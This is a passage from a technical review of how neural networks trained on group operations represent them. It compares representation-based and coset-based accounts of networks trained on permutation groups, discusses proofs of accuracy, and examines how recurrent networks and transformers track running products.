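A neuron that specialises in one frequency can still show several in a Fourier transform if its wave is square. A perfect square wave with frequency $k$ also has components at $3k$ and $5k$, with a third and a fifth of the main amplitude, and only 81% of its power is at $k$. A test that requires 90% of the power at one frequency would therefore reject a neuron with a perfect square wave. The extra components were weaker in the trained waves. In wider networks, the component at $3k$ reached 0.22 of the main amplitude, and the one at $5k$ reached 0.07, barely above the background of 0.04 to 0.06.

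Such a neuron should count as carrying one frequency, not three. The extra components have fixed sizes and phases relative to the main one, so they describe the shape of a single wave and add no independent feature. The two frequencies in the bilinear network's columns were independent, since unmixing could separate them. A square wave can be recognized by components at small odd multiples of the main frequency, with sizes that shrink as the multiple grows and phases locked to the main component. Being a multiple is not enough to identify a harmonic, because with a prime modulus every nonzero frequency is a multiple of every other.

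He and colleagues saw a milder form of the effect. Their ReLU neurons started with a single frequency $k$ and acquired small components at $3k$ and $5k$ in the input weights, and at $2k$ and $3k$ in the output weights. Their fitted cosines still matched the final weights almost perfectly. The two studies differ in modulus, in the share of pairs used for training and in whether both inputs use the same weights, and neither shows which of these differences produces the squarer waves.

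A ReLU gives square waves an advantage. With input weights of 1 and −1, the two inputs add up to 2, 0 or −2, and the ReLU passes only the 2. The neuron is then an AND gate, which responds only when both residues lie in its positive half of the circle. Swaroop calculated the signal that an average neuron sends to the correct answer, relative to its random variation. It was 0.299 for square input weights with cosine output weights and 0.281 for cosines for both. In hand-built networks with 64 neurons, the square version was right on 44% of inputs and the cosine version on 37%. When a squaring function replaced the ReLU, the square version was right on 80% and the cosine version on 96%. Swaroop trained networks with five activation functions, and only those with a ReLU produced square waves.

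The frequencies and phases were in place long before the networks could generalise. Swaroop took a network that had just memorised its training data and got every held-out pair wrong. Replacing its weights with ideal square and cosine waves, while keeping only each neuron's main frequency and phases, raised accuracy to 85%. The same procedure gave 96% on networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong, which had reached only 0.4% before the replacement. It did no better than chance on random weights, so the frequencies and phases must come from training. But the replacement also makes all the neurons equally strong and removes their biases. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, the accuracies just after memorisation were between 37% and 63%. The neurons therefore specialise early, as the race would predict, before the balance between them develops.

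The studies report different results for the hyperbolic tangent activation function. It has no quadratic term at zero, and networks that used it generalised very poorly in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, as the paper's theory implies. Swaroop's tanh networks reached 99.6% on held-out pairs, although the output phase was off by half a turn in many neurons. The results probably differ because Swaroop's neurons have biases and the others do not, though neither paper tests this. A bias moves the neuron to a curved part of the function, where there is a quadratic term. This term has the opposite sign to the bias, and changing its sign is equivalent to shifting the phase by half a turn.

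## Do networks learn a group's matrix representations or its cosets?

The frequencies that neurons specialise in are the irreducible representations (irreps) of addition modulo $p$. When a group's elements don't commute, some of its irreps are larger matrices, and a network that used them would need a way to multiply matrices with a layer of ReLUs. Two teams trained the same kind of network on the same group and disagreed about whether it multiplies matrices.

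### The representation-based algorithm

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that it does. To combine the group elements $a$ and $b$ using an irrep $\rho$, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1}) = \rho(abc^{-1})$.

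With suitable coordinates, the matrices of a real irrep only rotate and reflect, so no diagonal entry exceeds 1 and the trace of a $d \times d$ matrix is at most $d$. Only the identity matrix reaches this maximum. The correct answer $c = ab$ always gives the identity matrix. If the irrep assigns a different matrix to every element, no other answer reaches a trace of $d$.

The permutations of three objects form the smallest group that needs matrices. This is the triangle group $D_3$ again, since each symmetry of a triangle permutes its three corners. In its two-dimensional irrep, the identity has trace 2, the two rotations have trace −1 and the three reflections have trace 0. Take $a = r$ and $b = s$, so the correct answer is $rs$:

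$$\rho(r)\rho(s) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \rho(rs).$$

For $c = rs$, multiplying by $\rho(c^{-1})$ gives the identity matrix and a score of 2. For $c = s$ or $c = r^2s$, it gives a rotation and a score of −1. For $c = e$, $r$ or $r^2$, it gives a reflection and a score of 0.

In the special case of modular addition, the matrix is a rotation by $2\pi k(a+b-c)/p$. Its trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is twice the score that each frequency $k$ contributes in the addition algorithm.

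### Evidence for the matrices

The main test case in Chughtai et al. was $S_5$, the group of permutations of five objects, which has 120 elements and 14,400 pairs of inputs.

The network had a separate embedding for each input, 128 ReLU neurons and a layer of output weights. $S_5$ has seven irreps, and two of them matter most here. The sign irrep sends a permutation to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The five-by-five permutation matrices all leave the vector $(1,1,1,1,1)$ unchanged, and the standard irrep is their action on the four-dimensional space orthogonal to it.

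Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence:

- **Logits.** The logits had a correlation of 0.77 with the trace scores of the standard irrep, 0.51 with those of the sign irrep and zero with the rest. Together the two patterns explained 84.8% of the variance. Using only these two patterns as the logits lowered the loss by 70%.
- **Embeddings and output weights.** An embedding of 120 elements can have rank 120, but these had rank 17, with 16 dimensions for the entries of a four-by-four matrix and one for the sign. The same two irreps accounted for 94% of the variance in the output weights.
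- **Neurons.** The neurons split into 119 that used the standard irrep, seven that used the sign and two that never fired. A linear map could read $\rho(ab)$ from the activations almost exactly.
- **Ablations.** Removing the standard irrep's $\rho(ab)$ from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of a uniform guess. Removing the parts that depended on $\rho(a)$ or $\rho(b)$ alone changed nothing.

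None of this explains how ReLUs multiply two matrices. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons came from $\rho(ab)$. Another 77% came from $\rho(a)$ or $\rho(b)$ alone, and 12% came from none of the three.

Finding $\rho(ab)$ in the activations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows from the logits. If the logits are trace scores for an irrep of dimension $d$ of a group with $|G|$ elements, then for the irreps of $S_5$

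$$\sum_c \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big)\,\rho(c) = \frac{|G|}{d}\,\rho(ab).$$

The logits are a linear function of the activations, so a linear map can recover $\rho(ab)$ from the activations of any network with this design and these logits, regardless of how it computes the logits.

### Neurons that test for cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. They plotted what one input contributes to a neuron before the ReLU and saw only a few distinct values. Each value belonged to one coset of a subgroup with 20 elements. To check whether this was general, they defined a score for how closely a function $f$ on the group follows the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

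$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{\text{cosets}} \text{variance of } f \text{ within the coset}}{\text{variance of } f \text{ over the whole group}}.$$

A score of 0 means $f$ is constant on every coset. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups and $S_6$ has 1,455, few enough to test them all. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below a millionth.

One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the product $ab$ sends object 5 to place 1. In the product, $b$ acts first. Suppose $b$ sends 5 to place $i$, and $a$ sends whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. Then $ab$ sends 5 to 1 exactly when $i = j$. The neuron receives $6 - 2j$ from the first input and $2i - 6$ from the second, so it computes

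$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(i-j)\big).$$

The permutations $a$ with a given $j$ form a coset, as do the permutations $b$ with a given $i$, so each input's contribution is constant on cosets. If the neuron fires, $ab$ does not send 5 to 1, and the output weights favour answers that also don't. The neuron is silent when $i = j$ and when $i < j$, but a second neuron with the signs reversed fires when $i < j$. The pair computes $2|i-j|$, which is zero only when $ab$ sends 5 to 1. The results of 25 such tests, one for each object and place, determine the whole permutation, and none of the steps involves multiplying matrices.

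The sign irrep is an exception, and the two teams agree about it. Its matrices are single numbers, and two ReLU neurons can multiply them, because $1 - |x - y| = xy$ whenever $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1. The even permutations also form a subgroup whose other coset is the odd permutations, so the same circuit fits both accounts.

When Stander and colleagues removed every neuron with a score of 1 or more, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two. The remaining, coset-like neurons are therefore enough to do the task.

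### Why both accounts fit the same Fourier spectrum

A coset test is made of matrix entries. On the triangle group, consider the function that equals 1 if $g$ leaves corner 1 in place and 0 otherwise. Let $u_1$ be the unit vector that points to corner 1. The inner product of $u_1$ with $\rho(g)u_1$ is 1 if the corner stays put and $-\tfrac12$ if it moves, so the function equals

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\, u_1^\top \rho(g)\, u_1.$$

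This is a constant plus a combination of the entries of $\rho(g)$, just as the coset detector on $C_6$ was a constant plus a pure wave. Stander and colleagues prove the general rule: if a function is constant on the cosets of $H$, its Fourier transform is zero at every irrep that has no nonzero vector fixed by all of $H$. For small subgroups this rules out little, but for large ones it can leave a single irrep besides the constant:

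| Subgroup of $S_5$ | Elements | Where its coset test has its power, apart from the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Even permutations | 60 | sign, 100% |
| Permutations that fix one object | 24 | standard, 100% |
| $F_{20}$, the subgroup in the first histogram | 20 | one five-dimensional irrep, 100% |
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | three irreps: 44%, 44% and 11% |
| The identity and one swap | 2 | five irreps, none above 31% |

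The logits don't distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose a network scores each answer $c$ by the number of objects that $c$ and $ab$ send to the same place, which is the number of cosets they share. This number is the trace of the permutation matrix of $abc^{-1}$, which is always 1 more than the trace in the standard irrep. With three objects, the counts are 3 for the right answer and 1 or 0 for the wrong ones, and the corresponding traces are 2, 0 and −1. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the two scores give identical predictions.

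The accounts still differ on individual neurons. The matrix algorithm does not explain why trained neurons pass the coset test. A network that stored arbitrary combinations of matrix entries would have the same spectrum as the trained ones but would fail the test, because many combinations are not constant on any cosets. The trace, for example, takes its highest value only at the identity. The coset account does not explain why each trained neuron uses only one irrep when most coset tests spread over several, a gap that Stander and colleagues acknowledge.

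They also cited correlations between neurons' output weights as evidence. These averaged 0.81 for neurons that tested for the same coset. The average was about zero for neurons that tested for cosets of different but conjugate subgroups (subgroups that turn into one another when the objects are relabelled), even though such neurons often share an irrep. However, different entries of one matrix irrep are also uncorrelated, so this result is compatible with the matrix account too.

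Their interventions turned out to be less informative than they had hoped. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group offers a coset circuit only the approximate cosets described earlier. The interventions had the same effects:

| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
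|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both groups, an effect Stander and colleagues had considered peculiar to coset circuits. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. Wu and colleagues explain that, as in modular addition, the x/2 terms cancel across neurons, so switching to the absolute value just doubles the remaining |x|/2 terms.

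### Corners that the matrices permute

Wu and colleagues base their unified account on a detail that both teams had missed. They found that the weights of each irrep's neurons contain a finite set of vectors, called a $\rho$-set, that the irrep's matrices permute. For the triangle group, the three corners of the triangle form such a set. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In networks trained on two other groups, the vectors they extracted formed a tetrahedron and an icosahedron.

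A neuron picks two of these corners, $u$ and $u'$, and a direction $v$ that it shares with the other neurons of the circuit. The whole circuit contributes

$$-\sum_{u,\,u'} u^\top\rho(c)\,u'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[u^\top\rho(a)\,v - v^\top\rho(b)\,u'\big]$$

to the logit of $c$. Inside the ReLU, $\rho(b)u'$ is the corner to which $b$ moves $u'$, and $u^\top\rho(a)$ is the corner that $a$ moves to $u$, written as a row. The neuron compares the positions of these two corners along $v$. If they are the same corner, $ab$ moves $u'$ to $u$ and the two terms cancel.

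This is the coset test again. In the example with five objects, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five corners along $v$. The weights are also combinations of the entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets exactly when it has this form.

For the triangle group, the circuit needs nine neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners. Let the corners' positions along $v$ be 1, 0 and −1. For any inputs, the nine neurons together compare every ordered pair of positions once, so three neurons are active, with activations 1, 1 and 2. Each active neuron adds half its activation to each answer that fails its test and subtracts its full activation from each answer that passes.

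The correct answer fails every active neuron's test, because a neuron is silent whenever $ab$ passes. It therefore scores $\tfrac12(1 + 1 + 2) = 2$. A wrong answer always passes at least one active neuron's test. Relative to the correct answer, it moves at least two corners to new positions, and since the changes in position add up to zero, at least one is positive. With $a = r$ and $b = s$, and corner 1 at position 1, corner 2 at 0 and corner 3 at −1, the scores are:

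| Answer $c$ | Trace score | Corners sent to the same place as by $ab$ | Corner circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $rs$ (correct) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| $r$ or $r^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $e$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $s$ or $r^2s$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The corner circuit gets the right answer without reproducing the trace. In this example, the trace explains 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores, and the rest depends on the direction $v$. Some of the 15% of logit variance that the two irreps' traces did not explain on $S_5$ may have the same source.

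The number of corners also helps explain which irreps networks learn. Over 50 training runs, Chughtai and colleagues found the standard irrep far more often than its product with the sign irrep. Both have four dimensions, and the product performs better for weights of the same total size. But the standard irrep's smallest set has five corners, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons, while the product needs ten corners and 100 neurons. A complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep would take 400 neurons in a layer of 128, and no run learned it. Some runs did learn a five-dimensional irrep whose complete circuit takes 144 neurons, so the count is not a strict limit.

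### Turning an explanation into a proof

How much of a trained network does this account explain? Wu and colleagues tested it by using it to prove a lower bound on accuracy. Their program receives the network's weights and a description that assigns an irrep and corners to each neuron. It then works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin. In a corner circuit the logits depend only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs and a single pair is enough.
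3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

A false description can't produce a false guarantee. It makes the idealised network a poor match, so the limit in the third step grows and the bound falls towards zero. Simply running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy, but it took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 for the proof. The saving matters as evidence, since it means the description captures regularities that brute force ignores. (The time doesn't include finding the description in the first place.)

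The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because it was zero for another 45 networks, although these also answered correctly. In the remaining 55, Wu and colleagues saw no departure from the corner circuit, and the guarantee averaged 91.7%. Some of the networks with a zero guarantee used different directions $v$ in different neurons. These tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as neurons in modular addition approximate an integral. In networks trained on other groups, 48% departed from the corner circuit for permutations of four objects and 78% for the even permutations of five.

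Every neuron description in the earlier papers also held in the 45 unexplained networks, where each neuron used a single irrep and was constant on cosets. Those descriptions don't explain how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues tried to build a proof from the coset account alone, and it guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. That account doesn't specify which values a neuron should assign to its cosets, so the program had to allow for the worst possible values. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against one, because a less pessimistic translation into a proof might have done better.

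### What the 2026 theorem proves

All of this describes networks after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, from June 2026, proves where training leads for any finite group. For all starting weights except a set of probability zero, each neuron converges to one irrep other than the constant one, together with its complex conjugate. The theorem also describes the weights that remain. For an irrep with real matrices, they have the form

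$$q^\top\rho(a)\,p, \qquad p^\top\rho(b)\,r, \qquad q^\top\rho(c)\,r$$

for the two inputs and the output, up to positive factors, where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are vectors. This generalises the phase rule for modular addition, and the corner neurons have the same form.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU.
- Training uses every pair of inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover generalisation to unseen pairs.
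- Each weight vector keeps a length of 1 while its direction changes, and a second stage of training adjusts the neurons' strengths.
- The outputs start small enough to replace the true loss with a simpler one. The paper shows that training on the two losses stays close for any fixed length of time, but the convergence happens in the limit of infinite time and only for the simpler loss.

The paper proves how the neurons divide themselves among the irreps only for groups whose elements commute.

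The theorem gives a reason for the single irreps that the coset account could not explain, at least for squaring networks. It doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't address cosets. Its conditions hold for any unit vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$, and most choices give weights that are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup.

A short calculation suggests that squaring networks could even multiply matrices as Chughtai and colleagues proposed. Squaring the sum of the two input terms produces the product

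$$2\,q^\top\rho(a)\,pp^\top\rho(b)\,r.$$

If different neurons have evenly spread directions $p$, the matrices $pp^\top$ average to a multiple of the identity, which leaves $q^\top\rho(a)\rho(b)\,r$, a combination of entries of the matrix product. In the ReLU networks that fit the corner account, the neurons of a circuit share one direction, so this averaging can't happen. Which account is right may therefore depend on the activation function. But the two sets of networks also differ in weight decay and in how much of the table they trained on, and no experiment has yet varied these three factors one at a time.

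## How do hidden states carry a running group product?

The circuits in the last section multiply only two group elements. To multiply a longer sequence, a network can combine all the elements at once or keep a partial product in its hidden state, the activation vector it carries from one step or layer to the next. Marchetti and colleagues compare these options on a task they call sequential group composition. The network receives $k$ elements of a finite group in order and must output the product $g_1g_2\cdots g_k$.

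### The cost of multiplying everything at once

Marchetti and colleagues prove that no linear network can do this task. They then study two-layer networks in which each neuron adds up one number from every input and applies a polynomial of degree $k$, such as the $k$th power. The output needs products that contain one factor from each input, and the neurons have to build them from powers of sums. For two factors, two squares are enough:

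$$z_1z_2 = \tfrac14\big[(z_1+z_2)^2 - (z_1-z_2)^2\big].$$

Three factors take four cubes:

$$z_1z_2z_3 = \tfrac1{24}\big[(z_1+z_2+z_3)^3 - (z_1+z_2-z_3)^3 - (z_1-z_2+z_3)^3 + (z_1-z_2-z_3)^3\big].$$

Each further factor doubles the number of powers, and a theorem from algebra rules out any formula with fewer than $2^{k-1}$ of them. For the cyclic group with $n$ elements, the full solution that Marchetti and colleagues construct has

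$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\lfloor n/2\rfloor$$

neurons, where the factors besides $2^{k-1}$ pay for the different phases and frequencies. They trained 2,205 networks on sequences of two to six elements, and the width at which training succeeded grew roughly as the formula predicts.

The exponential growth in the number of neurons comes from both the activation function and having only two layers. For modular addition, a two-layer ReLU network could add the residues as ordinary numbers. Six residues modulo 10 have a total between 0 and 54, and 54 ReLUs that switch on at different totals can produce any function of the total, including its remainder. The formula above gives 1,120 neurons for the same task. This shortcut works only if the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and training may not find it.

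The theory also predicts that a two-layer network with very small starting weights learns the irreps one at a time, starting with the strongest in the input encoding, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes for frequencies. If each group element has its own coordinate in the encoding, all irreps start with equal strength, but for a sequence of $k$ elements, an irrep with $d\times d$ real matrices is at a disadvantage by a factor of $d^{(k-1)/2}$. On the triangle group, this gives the sign irrep an advantage over the two-dimensional one of 1.4 for two elements and 4 for five. In experiments on this group, the delay between learning the two irreps grew with sequence length, although Marchetti and colleagues also increased the size of the starting weights with length.

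### Reusing a circuit for two elements

Multiplication in a group is associative, so a network can also multiply two elements at a time. Take a two-layer squaring network that multiplies pairs, and call its weights for the first input, the second input and the output $L$, $R$ and $O$. A recurrent network can reuse them at every step:

$$h_i = \big(LO\,h_{i-1} + R\,x_{g_i}\big)^2,$$

where $x_{g_i}$ is the encoding of the new element and the square acts on each neuron separately. $O$ turns the old hidden state into an encoding of the product so far, and $L$ feeds that encoding back in as the first factor. The width doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

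A deep network can arrange the same multiplications as a tree. The first layer multiplies neighbouring pairs, the next multiplies neighbouring results, and about $\log_2 k$ layers finish the job. For eight elements of the cyclic group with ten elements, the constructions compare as follows:

| Network | Neurons | Stages of multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, eighth powers | 5,760 | 1 |
| Recurrent, squares | 30, reused at each step | 7 |
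| Deep, squares | 120, 60 and 30 | 3 |

The recurrent construction also predicts what its mixing matrix $LO$ looks like. The entry that connects neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is the inner product of $j$'s output weights with $i$'s weights for the first factor. If the two neurons use different frequencies, this is a sum such as

$$\sum_{a=0}^{p-1}\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi k' a}{p} = 0.$$

For any finite group, weights that belong to different irreps are orthogonal, so sorting the neurons by irrep makes the weight matrix block diagonal, with one block per irrep. Squaring acts on each neuron separately, so it doesn't mix the blocks either. The recurrent network is therefore equivalent to a set of smaller networks, each of which updates its own part of the product and adds its result to the output.

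Training appears to find this arrangement in the recurrent networks that Marchetti and colleagues trained on $C_n \times C_n$. The elements of this group are pairs of residues that add separately, and its irreps are pairs of frequencies. The networks learned the irreps one at a time. Their output weights specialised in single irreps, and their mixing matrices became approximately block diagonal. The hidden state as a whole carries many frequencies, but each has its own neurons and recurrence, so there is no superposition in this report's sense. Marchetti and colleagues call this "partial empirical evidence", since their theory of training covers only the two-layer case. A stronger test would delete one block and check whether the network loses only that irrep's contribution.

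### A recurrent network that adds modulo 113

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, studied a more conventional recurrent network with 256 tanh neurons. The network reads two residues modulo 113 followed by an equals sign. Rangamani trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and after about 4,000 passes through that data it also answered the remaining pairs correctly.

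Rangamani found that six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) contained most of the power in the embedding, the output weights and the hidden state after each of the three symbols. The architecture doesn't force the embedding and the output weights to use the same frequencies, because the two matrices don't share parameters.

Six frequencies need twelve dimensions, and the weights used about that many. Rangamani used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into components, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along each one. The network kept 100% accuracy with only the top 12 components of the embedding, the input weights and the output weights. The matrix that carries the hidden state from step to step needed 32. With only the discarded components, the network did no better than chance.

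In the output weights, the twelve components formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency, as expected for a cosine and a sine. The other matrices separated less cleanly. For example, the first component of the embedding mixed frequencies 47 and 29. This doesn't mean the two frequencies overlap, because the decomposition ranks directions by strength and can mix channels of similar strength even when they are perpendicular.

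Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or more. Rangamani then removed them cumulatively:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% (chance) |

The pattern is consistent with the idea that using more frequencies widens the margin. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a margin of only 0.0015, so small flaws in the trained weights are enough to change the prediction.

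To check that the network computes the sum, Rangamani projected the final hidden state onto each frequency's directions and fitted $\alpha\cos\omega(a+b) + \beta\sin\omega(a+b)$, with relative errors between 0.3% and 1.7%. This is good evidence about what the final state contains, but it doesn't show how the tanh neurons multiply the cosines and sines of the two inputs. As with $\rho(ab)$ in the networks trained on permutations, such a final state follows almost automatically from correct answers and output weights that use only a few frequencies. The mixing matrix's 20 extra components may be part of the explanation for the multiplication.

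Networks trained on 30% to 70% of the pairs had the same structure, with six to eight frequencies and twice as many components in the embedding, input and output weights. The components matched frequencies more cleanly in some runs than in others. All these networks perform a single addition, so although the frequencies appear in a recurrent state, the results don't show whether that state can carry a total through a long sequence.

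### Scans and a parity shortcut in transformers

In a transformer, each position uses attention to read the earlier ones, and no hidden state passes from one step to the next. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to compose up to 100 permutations of three or five objects and output the running product after each one. Most of their detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model already pretrained on text.

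They considered four algorithms that a transformer might use and found no evidence of two: multiplying one permutation per layer from left to right, and, for three objects, computing the whole product in a fixed number of layers. Some of their networks instead behaved as if they used an associative scan, the transformer's version of the tree above. After layer $l$, each position holds the product of the most recent $2^l$ permutations, which it gets by combining the product it already held with the one held $2^{l-1}$ positions earlier, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations.

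Other networks first computed the parity of the product (even or odd), which is the only information the sign irrep carries. Parities add modulo 2, so a network can find the parity of a long product by counting the odd permutations, without composing them. These networks then used a scan to work out which permutation of that parity the product was. Networks that differed only in the order of their training data could learn either mechanism.

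To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to read the product and its parity from each layer. In both kinds of network, the share of products that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from a scan. In the parity networks, parity became readable in the early layers, well before the full product. With three objects, a probe at that stage gave the correct permutation a probability of about one third, as expected from knowing only the parity. In the pure scan networks, parity was readable only in the final layer or not at all.

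The second was activation patching. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation of a sequence and ran the network on the altered version. At one layer, they then replaced the activations of the first $t$ positions with those from the original run, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the original answer. In a scan, information about the first permutation moves to later positions with each layer, so the number of positions that must be restored to recover the original answer roughly doubles each time. Both kinds of network matched this pattern when the original and altered products had the same parity.

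When the original and altered sequences had different parities, patching after a parity network's early layers moved the prediction only part of the way back, towards answers that were right except for their parity. By then the last position already holds the altered sequence's parity, so restoring earlier positions can't correct it. Pure scan networks still showed the ordinary pattern.

The third clue came from attention heads, the units that control which positions a network reads. In the parity networks, some early heads concentrated on odd permutations, and the clearest did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in a pure scan network did so at more than 6%. Li and colleagues caution that these signatures are necessary for their algorithms but not sufficient, so the real computations may be messier.

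In the parity networks with three objects, the hidden states for the six possible products sit near the corners of a triangular prism in activation space. Position along one axis gives the parity. Projected onto the plane perpendicular to that axis, the states form three clusters, each with one even and one odd permutation. This is multiplexing without superposition, at least between parity and cluster. A sign irrep on the axis and a triangle's corner moved by the two-dimensional irrep in the plane would produce the same shape.

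In the example that Li and colleagues give, a single swap relates the two members of every cluster, so the clusters are cosets of a two-element subgroup. This is not evidence that the networks use cosets, because there are only six ways to pair three even permutations with three odd ones, and all six produce cosets of such a subgroup. The pairing varied between networks.

Separate directions don't imply separate computations either. Suppose the clusters are $\{e, s\}$, $\{r, rs\}$ and $\{r^2, r^2s\}$ in the notation of the triangle group, and the next element is $r$. From $e$ the product moves to $r$, in the second cluster, and from $s$ it moves to $sr = r^2s$, in the third. The network therefore needs the parity to update the cluster. In the recurrent construction of Marchetti and colleagues, by contrast, each irrep is updated from its own previous value, because the network keeps enough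 of the two-dimensional irrep to multiply its full matrices. The cluster's dependence on parity might be one reason the parity networks tended to generalise worse to longer sequences. Beyond a certain length they still got the parity right but not the permutation.

The parity networks learned parity over the whole sequence before they learned the permutations. Marchetti and colleagues predict this order because long sequences favour small irreps such as the sign. But the scan networks learned both together, so the prediction doesn't hold in general. Pythia models that had been trained on ordinary text usually learned the pure scan, while those that had not usually learned the parity mechanism. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases. Even text-trained Pythia models learned the parity mechanism if they were trained on parity first.

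### Permutations as reflections

Li and colleagues supervised their transformers with the correct running product at every position. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) made this supervision sparser by turning the task into Python sessions that shuffle variables and only occasionally print one. A pretrained transformer lost track of the variables as the printed values became rarer. DeltaNet, a recurrent network, learned the task and still worked on sequences longer than those in its training.

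DeltaNet's hidden state is a matrix $H$, and each of its heads updates its own copy by

$$H_i = (I - \beta_i q_iq_i^\top)H_{i-1} + \beta_i q_iv_i^\top,$$

where the network computes the unit vector $q_i$, the vector $v_i$ and the number $\beta_i$ from the current symbol. If $\beta_i = 2$, the matrix in front of $H_{i-1}$ is a reflection. With $q_i = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt2$, it swaps the first two rows of the hidden state and leaves the others alone. Since every permutation is a sequence of swaps, this gives a linear update a direct way to carry a running product of permutations.

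One head in the trained network consistently set $\beta$ close to 2, and its vectors $q_i$ occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. Swaps would produce this pattern, because the directions for all ten swaps of five objects span only four dimensions, the space of the standard irrep. Siems and colleagues then limited $\beta$ in one head at a time so that the head could no longer produce reflections. Accuracy dropped only when they limited the head they had picked out. The same network with $\beta$ limited to 1 from the start of training failed to learn the task reliably. The intervention locates the tracking in that head, but it doesn't establish that the head represents each swap in these exact coordinates.

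### Inputs of different ages in one state

A running product takes up the same amount of space no matter how many elements have been multiplied, because each new product replaces the old one. A network that has to repeat its inputs later must store them separately, and its hidden state can run out of dimensions. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analysed recurrent networks with random weights that store a whole sequence as a sum in one state. Recent items are easier to retrieve than old ones if the weights shrink the state at each step or the neurons saturate.

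*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies trained networks using a delayed-recall task. At each step, the network receives a new input and must output the one from $k$ steps ago. It therefore has to hold $k+1$ values at once, from the newest input to the one that is due. Much of the analysis uses a two-dimensional hidden state.

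With a single feature and a linear recurrence, the hidden state is

$$h_t = \sum_{s} f_{t-s}\,A^s w,$$

where $w$ is the direction in which inputs enter and $A$ is the recurrent matrix. The input of age $s$ has the direction $A^sw$, so a value moves through activation space as it ages. The network can't choose these directions independently, as the toy autoencoder could, because one matrix determines the whole path.

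If the network reads the state along one direction, the input of age $s$ reaches the output with some weight $c_s$. The ideal is $c_k = 1$ and zero for all other ages. For inputs that are independent over time, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$(\sigma^2+\mu^2)(c_k-1)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_{s\neq k}c_s^2 + \mu^2\Big(\sum_{s\neq k}c_s\Big)^2 + 2\mu^2(c_k-1)\sum_{s\neq k}c_s.$$

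*The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025), a thesis on the same task, splits the loss into four terms of this kind: the error on the due input, the interference from each of the other ages separately (projection interference), the interference from several ages together (composition interference), and a correction for a nonzero mean. The last two matter little when inputs are sparse, because $\mu^2$ then shrinks faster than $\sigma^2$.

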